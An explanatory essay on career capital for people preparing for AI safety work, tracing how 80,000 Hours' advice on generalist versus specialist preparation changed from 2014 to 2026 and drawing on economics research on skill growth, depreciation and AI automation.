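# Career capital and the choice between generalist and specialist preparation for AI safety work

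## What career capital is made of

Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings a person accumulates that put them in a better position to contribute later. It matters in AI safety, the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious harm, because many people who want to join are students or work in other professions and must decide how long to prepare. Much of the advice they read comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

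AI safety jobs fall into four broad groups. Technical researchers and engineers test what AI models can do, study how they work inside, and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Policy staff analyse and draft laws, standards and company rules. Operations staff hire people, manage budgets and run programmes. Communicators explain the risks to the public and to officials. Employers include universities, charities, think tanks, government bodies and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. A job counts as direct work if its output is meant to reduce risks from AI. Preparation is time spent mainly on building career capital, with little direct contribution. The line between the two is blurry, since a junior researcher on a safety team usually does some of both.

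### The five components

80,000 Hours currently defines career capital as anything that accumulates and leaves a person better placed to make a difference or find a fulfilling career. This very broad definition comes from *Career capital*, a chapter of its career guide that Benjamin Todd published in May 2026. Almost every reasonable job adds some career capital, as an older 80,000 Hours article also titled *Career capital* noted, so the useful comparison is how much more one option adds than another.

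Skills and knowledge come first in the scheme because they are what a person has to offer. The guide gives the example of Daniel Ziegler, who could already code when he left college and wanted to do technical safety research. He and a housemate spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. They read 20 to 30 key papers and practised implementing the core algorithms. Ziegler then started as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team.

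Before the six weeks began, he had emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to enter the field, and he based his syllabus on their conversation. Connections are the second component of career capital. They are future collaborators, mentors, friends, and people who hear about jobs. This connection was useful because Amodei knew about the work, apart from any influence he had over hiring.

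Credentials are whatever lets a person prove their skills to someone who has not watched them work. Besides degrees, 80,000 Hours includes past achievements, references and reputation, and gives a writer's blog as an example. Ziegler's credentials included projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. People can have skills without credentials or credentials without the matching skills, so employers treat credentials as signals, meaning visible evidence of an ability they cannot observe directly.

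80,000 Hours estimates that this approach sped up Ziegler's career by at least several years. That estimate warrants a little caution because an adviser picked out his case after he had succeeded, he already had the programming ability the job required, and the guide gives no count of people who sent a similar email and heard nothing. His case is good evidence that a short period of well-targeted study can be enough, though we can infer little from it about how often that happens.

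Character fits the metaphor of capital less well than the other components do. The guide lists integrity, honesty, compassion, humility, respect for a group's norms and wise judgement, which it says people need to earn trust, work well with others and avoid doing harm. These traits might matter in AI safety work. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company finds, a few days before a launch, that the new model fails a safety test. Her colleagues want to ship, and much of her wealth is in company shares. Her technical skill let her find the failure, but whether she reports it plainly depends on her character. A job can also weaken someone's character while building the other components, so 80,000 Hours tells readers to consider a role's colleagues and built-in incentives as well as what it teaches. Character is a later addition to the list, perhaps because it fits the metaphor poorly. The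 older 80,000 Hours article has four components without it, and so does the EA Forum's *Career capital*, a 2022 wiki entry on effective altruism's main discussion site.

The last component is runway, the length of time a person could live comfortably with no income. It depends on spending as much as on savings. A software engineer with $36,000 in the bank who spends $3,000 a month has a year of runway. If she can live on $2,000 a month, she has a year and a half. If she wants to move into AI safety, her savings could pay for a few months of full-time study or let her accept a short research placement that might not lead to a job. The guide bases its claim that runway makes it easier to take risks and make big career changes on this kind of arithmetic and cites no study, but the claim seems hard to dispute.

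### Where the term comes from

In a note to the guide, 80,000 Hours says that the term "career capital" came from *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a 2012 book by Cal Newport, but the term is older. *The New Careers* (Arthur, Inkson and Pringle, 1999) has two chapters with "career capital" in their titles, and the term also appears in the title of a 2005 journal article, *Developing Career Capital for Global Careers* (Dickmann and Harris). *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the safer claim that the book popularised the term.

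Newport treats career capital as something to bargain with. His blog post *The Career Craftsman Manifesto* argued that the traits of great work, such as autonomy, creativity and impact, are rare and valuable, so a person needs a rare and valuable skill to offer in exchange. His later book, *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, adds that mastery alone is not enough, since many respected experts are miserable; a person also has to use the capital to get the right features of a working life. He was arguing against the advice to follow one's passion. 80,000 Hours kept the emphasis on skill but changed the capital's main purpose from getting a satisfying job to getting a useful one.

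Academic work on career capital starts with the question of what workers carry with them when they stop expecting one employer to manage their careers. *The components of career capital and how they are acquired* (Sutherland, Naidu and colleagues, 2015) credits the concept to a 1994 paper by Robert DeFillippi and Michael Arthur, which divided it into three kinds of knowing. Knowing how is skill and work-related knowledge. Knowing whom is the network of relations inside and outside the firm. Knowing why is a person's identity, motivation and sense of purpose at work.

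Knowing how and knowing whom closely match skills and connections. Knowing why has no close counterpart among the five components. Character is the nearest, but a person can have good character without being motivated, or the reverse. The three kinds of knowing leave out savings, and formal credentials don't clearly fit any of them. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu included both in his 1986 account of capital, which, as Sutherland and colleagues summarise it, covered income, social relationships and qualifications sanctioned by a recognised institution.

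There is some evidence that workers see motivation as an important part of career capital. Sutherland and colleagues drew up a list of 27 components from the literature and 21 interviews, then asked 200 South African knowledge workers in research and development, manufacturing, finance and the public sector to rate each from 1 to 5. Self-motivation and drive came first by a wide margin, followed by determination. Educational qualifications came 14th, technical ability 20th, and networking outside the company last. The exact order is weak evidence because the ratings are people's opinions of what matters rather than measurements of what advanced them, three of the four groups each came from a single organisation, and even the lowest item had a median rating of 4.

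The ratings also conflict with what Dickmann and Harris heard at a British multinational, where 12 of 14 managers described social capital as centrally important and said promotion depended largely on internal networks. A component's value evidently varies by employer. Motivation may still belong on the 80,000 Hours list, since a job can increase or reduce it, as it can a skill.

### General and specific capital

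Economists were treating skills as capital well before either tradition. Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, found that who pays for on-the-job training depends on where else the worker could use it. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist who learned his trade in the army is also worth more to steel and aircraft firms. Specific training, such as learning how one's own employer is organised, raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Completely specific training would have no value in other firms, but much real training is partly general and partly specific.

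In a competitive labour market, a firm that pays for general training gets nothing back. Once the training is over, rivals will offer the worker a wage that matches her new productivity, and her employer must match it or lose her. So the worker pays, by accepting a lower wage while she learns. With specific training, rivals have no reason to bid more, and the firm could in principle pay the whole cost and keep the whole return. But then it loses its investment if she quits, and if she had paid instead, she would lose hers if the firm dismissed her. Sharing the cost and the return gives both sides a reason to stay. Becker's formula for the wage during training is

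W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without spending time on training, C is the full cost of the training (including that lost output), and a is the share of the return that the firm collects. Say MP′ is $60,000 and C is $20,000. If the training is perfectly general, a is 0 and the trainee earns $40,000. If it is specific and the firm collects three quarters of the return, she earns $55,000.

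The American military was Becker's example of an employer that ignored this logic. It paid for much of its recruits' training, then paid skilled people less than civilian firms did. The more useful their skills were in civilian life, the less often they re-enlisted. Well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction to Becker's, but bases it on a field or type of role instead of a single firm. Its older article describes transferable capital as useful in many different options, with management skill and a widely recognised achievement as examples. Specialist capital, such as knowledge of one global problem and contacts among the people working on it, prepares a person for a narrow range of paths. Expertise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network,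 is specialist capital, yet it is fairly general in Becker's terms because several companies, universities and nonprofits could use it. Knowing the internal software of one AI company is both specialist and firm-specific. Economists also identify industry-specific and occupation-specific capital, which fall between general and firm-specific capital. *Human Capital Investment and Work Incentives* describes these as more prevalent than the firm-specific kind.

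If safety expertise is portable between employers, Becker's reasoning suggests that the trainee will pay for the training, or that a third party will, such as a donor who funds a fellowship (a time-limited placement that trains people and lets employers assess them). But his result assumes many competing firms. He noted that when an employer faces hardly any competition for its workers, practically all the training it gives becomes specific to that employer. A skill that only two or three AI companies can use is closer to that case, so those companies have more reason to pay for the training, and people with the skill have fewer employers to choose from.

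### How one component turns into another

Each component makes the others easier to gain, and skill usually comes first. In *Our new series on building skills*, 80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "build useful skills", because someone with something useful to offer finds it much easier to gain credentials and meet people.

The software engineer with $36,000 from the earlier example builds skill by learning to write evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can and will do. Her first achievement is publishing one that exposes a failure other tests had missed. Researchers start using it, and she gets a reputation for careful work. One of them writes to her about a project, which gives her a contact who can judge her ability and who hears about openings. None of this covers her rent. If the project offers three months of part-time work with no promise of a job, she may have to turn it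 down unless she has enough savings to leave her current employer.

A lack of skills or relationships can also damage other forms of career capital. A London School of Economics blog post describes business leaders who moved into new roles without the technical understanding or relationships they required. Some took up to 18 months to settle in, and the struggle often eroded their confidence and reputation, with several leaving the business.

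Anyone planning a career in AI safety therefore has two choices to make. One is whether to prepare or start direct work now. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who could work as an AI safety engineer today but is considering a PhD first, in the hope of reaching higher-impact research positions. The PhD might open those positions, but she would give up the work she could have done in the meantime, and she may lose interest in the goal before she finishes.

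The other choice is whether to build broad or deep capital. 80,000 Hours thinks the rewards of specialising are often high enough to justify the risk, especially for someone who keeps a few backup options. But it thinks people who are early in their careers or very unsure where they fit may do better to build transferable capital first and specialise later.

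## How the advice on career capital changed, 2014 to 2026

Building transferable capital while unsure and specialising later is close to what 80,000 Hours first recommended, but its advice was different for several years in between. The EA Forum's wiki entry traces the early version to an October 2014 article, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, in which 80,000 Hours advised people who were uncertain about their careers to build transferable capital, which it then called "flexible" capital. It reasoned that most people do their best work in their forties, and that by then the most important problems and openings will have changed in ways nobody can predict. A graduate who learns the details of a single problem therefore risks finding that her work on it is no longer needed in twenty years.

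*Four Decades of Good*, a reader's blog post from January 2018 summarising the guide, still put "valuable and flexible career capital early on" at the top of the practical suggestions. By then, 80,000 Hours no longer agreed with that advice.

### The turn to specialist capital

A month earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) had reported that some of its most engaged readers were choosing consulting, software engineering and tech startups because of the guide. The organisation thought these were rarely the best first jobs for someone focused on its top problems, and that most such people should go straight into one of its "priority paths", a short list of careers it was especially keen on, or perhaps to graduate school.

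It gave three reasons. First, someone who already knows which problem she wants to work on usually gains more from knowledge and contacts in that area than from skills that would be useful anywhere. Second, she can often gain that knowledge and those contacts in a job that does a lot of good immediately, so she may not have to give up impact now to build career capital. Third, the discount rates on talent in some of the priority paths were high and seemed to have risen. The discount rate is how much less a recruit is worth for each year she arrives later. If the rate were 20 per cent a year, for example, a recruit who arrived in three years would be worth about half as much as the same recruit today.

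The advice changed less than it appears to have. 80,000 Hours wrote its 2014 advice for uncertain people, and its 2017 advice still made an exception for anyone "very uncertain about what to aim for". The main change was in the intended reader. During 2017, the organisation stopped giving workshops and moved its advisers to one-to-one coaching for people who might soon enter a priority path. That September, the site had 162,640 visitors, 225 people applied for coaching, and 41 got it. Advice for those 41 would naturally lean towards specialising.

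80,000 Hours put all this under the heading "People misunderstand our views on career capital". That seems a bit unfair to readers who went into consulting after reading the guide. They had understood it well enough, since 80,000 Hours admitted in the same passage that it had overemphasized flexibility and had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking.

### The complaint about backup plans

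80,000 Hours was slow to correct its guide. It planned to publish an article in January 2018 and rewrite the chapter later that year. In *Our mistakes*, a public list it maintained until early 2023, it admits that it drafted two major articles but published neither for lack of writing time, and that it added a warning to the old chapter a year later than it should have.

The warning followed a critical post on the EA Forum. The critic pointed out that the guide would tell newcomers to build broad skills, while the opposite advice was in an annual report that few of them would open. The critic argued that if 80,000 Hours had changed its mind, it should change the page and stop blaming readers for misunderstanding it.

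The critic's larger complaint was that 80,000 Hours offered almost no concrete backup plans. The careers it recommended most were so competitive that the vast majority of people who followed its advice would end up doing something else. Its career quiz told the critic to join the British civil service whatever answers they gave, without asking whether they were British. One commenter thought the advice suited people at the level of the "top half of Oxford" and implicitly treated a programmer who earned $200,000 and gave away $60,000 as a failure.

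Staff conceded much of this. They apologised for leaving the chapter uncorrected and agreed that the quiz had major problems. They had already removed most links to the quiz, and later took it down. They also explained that they had chosen to look for a smaller number of people to fill the most pressing skill shortages, rather than try to be a general advice service for graduates who wanted to do good, and that they had not told the community this clearly enough.

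Staff denied that they had ignored backup plans. Their planning tool asked readers for a less competitive Plan B, and for a Plan Z if everything went wrong. The critic answered that the examples of Plan Z, such as moving back in with one's parents and working at a deli, assumed resources many people lack. Staff added that they had once reviewed less competitive careers, including allied health and web design, but the reviews took a long time to write, got little attention and, as far as they knew, changed nobody's plans. The poor response is weak evidence against the complaint, since readers who came for the competitive careers were the least likely to want the others. Staff also said they would count the programmer's case among the 150 or so best career changes they had recorded if their advice had led to the donations and the money went to a fund they rated highly.

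80,000 Hours was also unsure who could succeed in the careers it recommended. In early 2018, some leading people in AI safety told it that an aspiring researcher should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. By the end of that year it was suggesting the top ten, but it still did not know which standard was right. In 2020 it published a post on which career services it would not provide, so that other groups could fill the gaps.

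### Ngo's case for training elsewhere

In March 2019 Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued against this shift in *The career and the community*. He wrote that most people in effective altruism should spend at least their first few years building career capital, and that the movement put too much value on new graduates taking jobs at its own organisations.

Ngo objected partly to the word "skills". Effective altruists had first described their movement as short of money, then as short of talent. Many capable graduates took the talent shortage to mean that jobs would be easy to get, failed to get them, and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours then began writing about shortages of particular skills instead. Ngo expected readers to misunderstand this too, and to build skills while neglecting everything else that makes a person influential. He was excited about CSET, a technology policy think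 tank in Washington, largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and understood American politics. He granted that credentials are often overrated, and that many people keep building career capital without ever using it.

A graduate who joins an effective altruist organisation learns the skills it needs, meets people who share her values, and does useful work in the meantime. Ngo thought each of these advantages was smaller than it seemed:

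- Most important skills transfer. Leading one team is good practice for leading most others.
- The value of meeting more effective altruists drops quickly once a person knows enough of them to reach the rest through a friend.
- Early work is worth little compared with later work. He guessed, and called the guess "very uninformed", that a new graduate takes six months to two years to be worth more to an employer than she costs.

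Outside the movement she could find better mentors for most skills and take more risks, because success in the job would not be her main goal. If she was very good at it, she could stay and become, say, a senior executive at the World Bank. If not, she could apply for direct work with that experience. Ngo thought she might plausibly be over ten times as valuable by then as she had been straight out of university, though he was very unsure about that number.

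He was open about how much of this was guesswork, and he numbered his main assumptions and asked readers to criticize them. For AI safety, the weak assumption is that early work hardly matters. Losing the impact of the first three years matters little to someone who expects a forty-year career, but much more to someone who thinks the decisive period will be over in five years.

His argument about social pressure doesn't depend on that assumption. The people who gave out money and advice in effective altruism mostly worked at its organisations. They were older, well connected and sincerely convinced that their work mattered, so they encouraged others to join them. Students admired them and wanted to stay in the same circle. Each organisation also wanted as many applicants as possible, and the more people applied, the more selective and prestigious the jobs became. So even if every published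 article were accurate, graduates could still believe that one kind of job was clearly best. Ngo had once believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, an idea he had picked up mainly from other students. He couldn't recall reading it in any 80,000 Hours article.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied in the EA Forum comments that people who can get a prestigious general job can often get a more relevant one that is nearly as good a credential, such as a job at a leading think tank. The staff member suggested asking which option would leave a person further along in a priority path in five to ten years, and said that in their experience specialist capital was more often the better choice. They also worried that the post would put people off applying to effective altruist organisations at all.

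Ngo agreed that a think tank was a great first step and replaced one of his consulting examples with it. But he thought that few jobs were that good in every respect and that most graduates could not get one, so they faced a harder choice between breadth and depth than the reply suggested. Both may be right about the people they had in mind, since an adviser who mostly speaks to applicants with several good offers will see less of a trade-off than a typical graduate does.

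They also disagreed about how far the published advice favoured jobs at effective altruist organisations. Ngo thought at least six of the ten priority paths led mostly to such jobs. The staff member counted two, since someone interested in AI policy could also work in a government department or at RAND, a large research institute. Another commenter, who had asked around for advice the year before, had the strong impression that people at effective altruist organisations favoured jobs like their own, although few of them said so. This was consistent with Ngo's account. In its list of mistakes for 2019, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had not made the existence of high-impact jobs elsewhere clear enough, and said it had added more of them to its job board.

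### Back towards career capital

In its 2021 text, 80,000 Hours still favoured specialising, mainly because specialist capital is often necessary to enter the highest-impact jobs. It also thought that, surprisingly often, there was little conflict between building capital and taking the natural first step towards such a job. It still left room for unusual choices, such as that of a person deciding between consulting and a career as a magician, with a significant chance of a national television show in India. 80,000 Hours preferred the magician option because media connections would be more unusual and more useful than those of another consultant.

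By February 2024, 80,000 Hours thought the problem had reversed, and that many readers were now underrating career capital and choosing whatever job would do some good immediately. It responded with a series on eight kinds of useful skill, including research, policy, communication and building organisations. It argued that a few jobs do far more good than the rest and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so someone who neglects it may lose a lot later for a small gain now. 80,000 Hours thought this applied even to urgent problems, and that AI timelines should make little difference to whether someone does a machine learning doctorate. In a 2023 episode of 80k After Hours, Luisa Rodriguez and Alex Lawsen had discussed ten common career mistakes, including feeling that you must work directly on AI immediately and taking 80,000 Hours' own rankings too seriously.

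The 80,000 Hours guide from about the same time reused the 2014 title, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* It includes the story of Chantelle, who went straight from university to a small nonprofit working on pandemics, found little time to develop her skills, and burned out within months. She was happier in graduate school. 80,000 Hours again advised readers to put transferable capital first, all else equal, but acknowledged that all else is often not equal. Benjamin Todd added a counterexample from his own life. If he had known about career capital when he founded 80,000 Hours, he would probably have concluded that finance was the better preparation, and he thinks he would have been wrong.

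### The three mistakes in the 2026 guide

The May 2026 edition, which 80,000 Hours advertised as "revised and updated for an age of AI", is organised around two opposite errors: investing too little in career capital and investing too much. Its chapter on career capital, *How to get good at something useful*, begins with Kate, who made the mistake of not investing in herself. She joined a nonprofit straight out of university and soon hit a ceiling. She then spent several years working for companies, and now believes that beginning her career that way would have got her further.

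Another mistake is not finding out what would advance you fastest. Lauren Kuhns finished a psychology master's and continued into a doctorate despite her doubts. She disliked it, left academia as soon as she finished, and found that the doctorate did little to help her get the jobs she wanted. 80,000 Hours contrasts her with Rashida Polk, who after eight years as a nurse joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy. In under two years she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. To test whether you are chasing prestige, the guide suggests imagining that you could never tell anyone you had done the job and asking whether you would still want it.

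The remaining mistake is waiting too long to have an impact. Someone could work at a nonprofit for two years, or spend those years at Deloitte and then join the nonprofit. 80,000 Hours thinks Deloitte is worth it only if they end up in a significantly more senior role as a result.

Kate's story would fit in Ngo's post, but the warning against generic prestige repeats the 2017 position. The section on transferable and specialist capital no longer appears. The advice for someone who doesn't know where she wants to end up is now to ask where she would learn fastest, which might be at an obscure organisation with an excellent mentor.

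### Evidence, timelines and misreadings

The clearest reversals in the advice came from readers misreading earlier advice. In 2017 readers were preparing too generally, and by early 2024 they were not preparing enough. 80,000 Hours knew that a correction could go too far, because an earlier post meant to play down earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had left a much stronger impression than intended. In an informal poll in early 2020, engaged community members overestimated how highly 80,000 Hours staff valued AI careers, relative to the organization's other long-term priorities, by a factor of two to five. 80,000 Hours chose not to publish a blunt correction. By July 2022 it suspected that its recent content had understated how much AI mattered.

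Evidence about careers did less to change the advice. The 2021, 2023 and 2026 versions all include research on the age at which people do their best work, and the 2026 version adds figures on startup founders and members of Congress. This evidence supports investing in yourself but doesn't show whether to invest broadly or narrowly. The preference for specialist capital came largely from advisers' experience and from estimates of how urgently the field needed people. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it should have been more sceptical of its survey results on discount rates from leaders in the movement, though it did not think this affected its core advice. A year later, it found that when it claimed credit for getting people into good jobs sooner, it had not properly counted the career capital they would have built in the meantime, which made early entry look better than it was.

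80,000 Hours gradually gave AI timelines more weight in its advice. In 2021, discussing an AI safety engineer who was considering a doctorate, it wrote only that most researchers on the question of timing prefer to put resources towards pressing problems sooner. The 2023 version of the passage added that her work might come too late if transformative AI arrived first. In 2026, 80,000 Hours made how many years a person expects their work to matter one of the two main questions in deciding whether to delay, and said that anyone who expects AI to change everything within five years should set a much higher bar for delay. Even on that timeline, it thinks a year of preparation can be worthwhile, because it expects the most consequential moments to come when truly advanced systems are deployed or governments sign key treaties, and it wants people to be in the best possible position before then.

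## How skills grow and how they lose value

A year of preparation is worth the delay only if a person improves a lot during it and the improvement lasts. Economists have mostly studied improvement through earnings, because governments record the pay of millions of people and there is no comparable record of how useful their work is.

### Earnings, creative work and new companies

Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal about Life-Cycle Earnings*, used Social Security records for a tenth of American men from 1978 to 2013 to compare pay at 25 and 55 across groups ranked by lifetime earnings. Pay rose by about 60 per cent in the median group, 4.8-fold at the 95th percentile and about 28-fold in the top 1 per cent. Men in the bottom fifth earned less at 55 than at 25.

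80,000 Hours says that income peaks, on average, at more than double its level at age 25, and infers that most people take around 20 years to become fully productive. The average is about right, but very high earners raise it, so it's a poor guide to what a typical person can expect.

Pay can fall late in a career even when ability does not. Rupert and Zanella (2012), in *Revisiting wage, earnings, and hours profiles*, followed the same American workers for up to four decades. In six of the eight cohorts they studied, hourly wages did not decline before 65. Annual earnings fell earlier because many people began cutting their hours shortly after 50.

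Earnings grow fastest early in a career. According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by 80,000 Hours, average earnings grow by 6.5 per cent a year between ages 18 and 24, 3.3 per cent between 25 and 34, 1.9 per cent between 35 and 44, and almost nothing in the next decade. An early draft of the Guvenen study found nearly all the growth in the first decade of work, according to Equitable Growth's *The story of income growth over a lifetime*. 80,000 Hours concludes that the first few investments in career capital are the most valuable. That seems reasonable, although early pay may also rise because employers are finding out which workers are good.

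In creative work, the age of peak output varies more by field. Simonton's (1988) review of a century of research on age and achievement found that lyric poets, pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists tended to peak around 30, and their output later fell to less than a quarter of its maximum. Novelists, historians and philosophers peaked in their late forties or fifties and barely declined. Many other disciplines peaked at around 40. UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?* describes Simonton's later model of these careers, in which older people produce at about half their peak rate but still faster than in their first decade of work.

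Successful company founders are also older than people often assume. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay et al., 2020) found that the founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new American companies were 45 on average when they started. Software founders average 40. A founder aged 50 is about twice as likely as one aged 30 to reach a successful exit, such as selling the company.

### What the averages leave open

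None of these figures shows that a particular job made anyone better. Suppose a graduate joins a consultancy at 25 and earns 50 per cent more by 35. At the Bureau's average rate, her pay would have grown by about 38 per cent anyway. The consultancy may have added only the rest, or nothing if it hired her because she was already likely to do well. To know what the job did for her, we would have to compare her with similar people who went elsewhere.

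The way researchers group people can also exaggerate the growth. Guvenen and colleagues noted that the earnings curves of top lifetime earners are steep partly because a man whose pay rises quickly will end up with high lifetime earnings. Simonton discussed a related problem, the compositional fallacy, in which a group's curve has a shape that no individual career has. If some poets die at 40, the group writes less after 40 even if every survivor writes as much as before. He also discussed differential competition, in which a scientist may publish less at 60 than at 30 because she faces more rivals, even though she is just as able. Founders who start companies at 50 often have savings, contacts and a good job to leave, so they may pursue only their better ideas.

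Researchers may peak earlier in a young field like AI safety. The average age at which scientists do Nobel-winning research rose by six years over the twentieth century, plausibly because each generation had more to learn before it could contribute. A newcomer to a field with few textbooks and few veterans has less to catch up on. Daniel Ziegler, who could already program, needed only six weeks of study. Simonton's model measures time from the start of a career, so a lawyer who moves into AI safety at 40 may still have her best research years ahead of her.

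This probably applies less to AI policy work, which depends on long-established committees and agencies. Americans in their sixties are over four times as likely to be members of Congress as Americans in their thirties.

### Practice and feedback

People have more time to practise as they get older, and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought that how they used the time mattered most. He studied deliberate practice, in which a learner works on a specific weakness, usually with a teacher's help, and gets immediate feedback. A chess player might go through a master's game, choose each move before seeing the master's, and work out the reason for any difference. Ericsson found that world-class performance in fields such as chess, music and science usually took 10 to 30 years of focused practice, and that almost every expert had had a great mentor.

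*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2014) combined 88 studies to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance is explained by deliberate practice. Practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions.

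According to 80,000 Hours, Ericsson replied that few professionals do any deliberate practice, so studies of them can't show what it would achieve. If everyone in an office practises equally little, practice can't explain why some of them are better, even if an hour a day would help them all. But the result is still evidence against the idea that more hours alone make someone a better policy analyst or manager. Macnamara and colleagues also found that practice explained more in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, where a person can do the right thing and still get a bad outcome.

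AI safety jobs differ a lot in how quickly the work provides feedback. An engineer finds out within minutes whether her code runs. A researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth doing, unless a more experienced colleague reviews the design beforehand and points out its flaws. A policy analyst may never learn whether her memo changed a minister's mind. A good mentor is therefore more valuable in jobs where the work itself provides slower feedback.

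### Depreciation and remaining working life

Economists usually describe the growth and loss of skill with a model that Yoram Ben-Porath published in 1967. In a simple version, a worker divides her time each year between earning and learning, and her skill changes like this:

H′ = (1 − δ)H + A(sH)^α

H is her skill this year and H′ is her skill next year. The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of her skill that stops being useful each year because she forgets it or the world no longer needs it. She spends a share s of her working time on learning, and A measures how well she learns. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so doubling her investment in learning less than doubles the skill she gains.

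The more working years she has left, the larger s should be. Each hour of study costs her an hour's pay now and raises her pay every year until she retires. At 25 she has forty years to collect the return, so she should study a lot, but by 60 she should hardly study at all. This produces the curve in the earnings data, with fast growth early, then a plateau, and a decline if depreciation exceeds new learning. She also has more reason to learn if she expects to work longer hours later, since she will use the skill more.

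For someone planning to work on AI safety, the impact horizon takes the place of the years to retirement. Two skills might each add $10,000 of value in their first year of use, with one losing 5 per cent of its value a year and the other 20 per cent. Over thirty years, ignoring interest, the durable skill is worth about $157,000 and the perishable one about $50,000. Over five years, they are worth about $45,000 and $34,000. The shorter horizon lowers the value of both skills and removes most of the durable one's advantage. Someone who expects her work to matter mainly in the next five years can therefore worry less about whether a skill will last and more about how quickly she can learn it.

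Technical skills seem to go out of date quickly. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how much the skills employers asked for changed in each occupation, then compared graduates' earnings by subject and age. In a 2018 working paper from the same project, they reported that the earnings advantage of applied degrees such as engineering and computer science fell by more than half in the first decade of working life. Graduates in these subjects also tended to leave the fastest-changing jobs as they gained experience.

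Engineers' lead over other graduates shrank, which doesn't mean that their pay fell by half. The lead shrank partly because new graduates arrived with newer skills, and probably also because people in other occupations learned more on the job. The data also end before AI systems could write much useful code. Ben-Porath's model assumes a steady rate of depreciation, but a new AI system can reduce the value of a skill within months, even if the person who has it hasn't forgotten any of it.

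### What AI now does in coding and research

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, wrote that in June 2025 AI could only do software tasks of about an hour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A model that fails half the time still needs someone to notice its failures, but this is a very large change in under a year.

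The companies' own figures support this. Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (2026) said in *Research acceleration* that it now had an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

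These companies sell the models they are describing, and the share of code a model writes does not measure how much useful work it does. Independent research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

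Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering but fell short on the research, and the papers' authors rejected both results. We can't tell from two cases how often this happens, and newer models may do better. Still, this is close to the work that many safety researchers do.

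The software engineer who is learning to write evaluations has to decide which dangerous behaviour to test for, build the test, run it on several models, check that the scores mean what they seem to mean, and persuade someone to act on them. AI can now do much of the building and running. Her programming skills still help her spot a broken test, but they no longer set her apart as they would have in 2023. More of her value now comes from choosing a test that matters and noticing when a good score is misleading.

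### Four criteria for skills that gain value

Todd argued that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces and raises the value of whatever is still in short supply. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an American bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The total number of tellers grew for two decades, and tellers spent more time talking to customers. Then online banking replaced much of that work too, and teller employment has fallen since 2008.

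He proposed four criteria for picking skills that will gain value:

- AI finds the skill hard.
- People need it in order to put AI to use.
- It produces something the world could use far more of.
- Other people find it hard to learn.

Todd looked for skills that meet at least two of these four criteria, and ideally all of them. His list included leadership, using AI to solve real problems, and getting things done in government. Another edition of the same essay, 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, lists coding, applied maths and routine analysis among the skills with an uncertain future.

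Difficulty for AI is the least stable of the four. Todd expected AI to struggle most with long, messy tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as directing a novel research project, but he acknowledged that fast progress could prove him wrong. Length has already become a weaker barrier, while messiness appears to have weakened less, judging by the two rejected research results. Such predictions have a poor record, though. Todd noted that Frey and Osborne's well-known estimates of which jobs computers could take over assumed that social skills would resist automation, yet therapy chatbots are now among the most popular uses of AI.

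A skill needed to put AI to use is more worth learning than one that is only hard to replace, because it becomes more valuable as models improve. A tailor who makes bespoke suits in Naples may be hard to replace, but better AI does not create more need for him. It does create more need for people who can give a group of AI agents clear instructions and catch their mistakes. These skills can also lose value, as the tellers' skills did when one wave of automation replaced the work that the previous wave had made more valuable.

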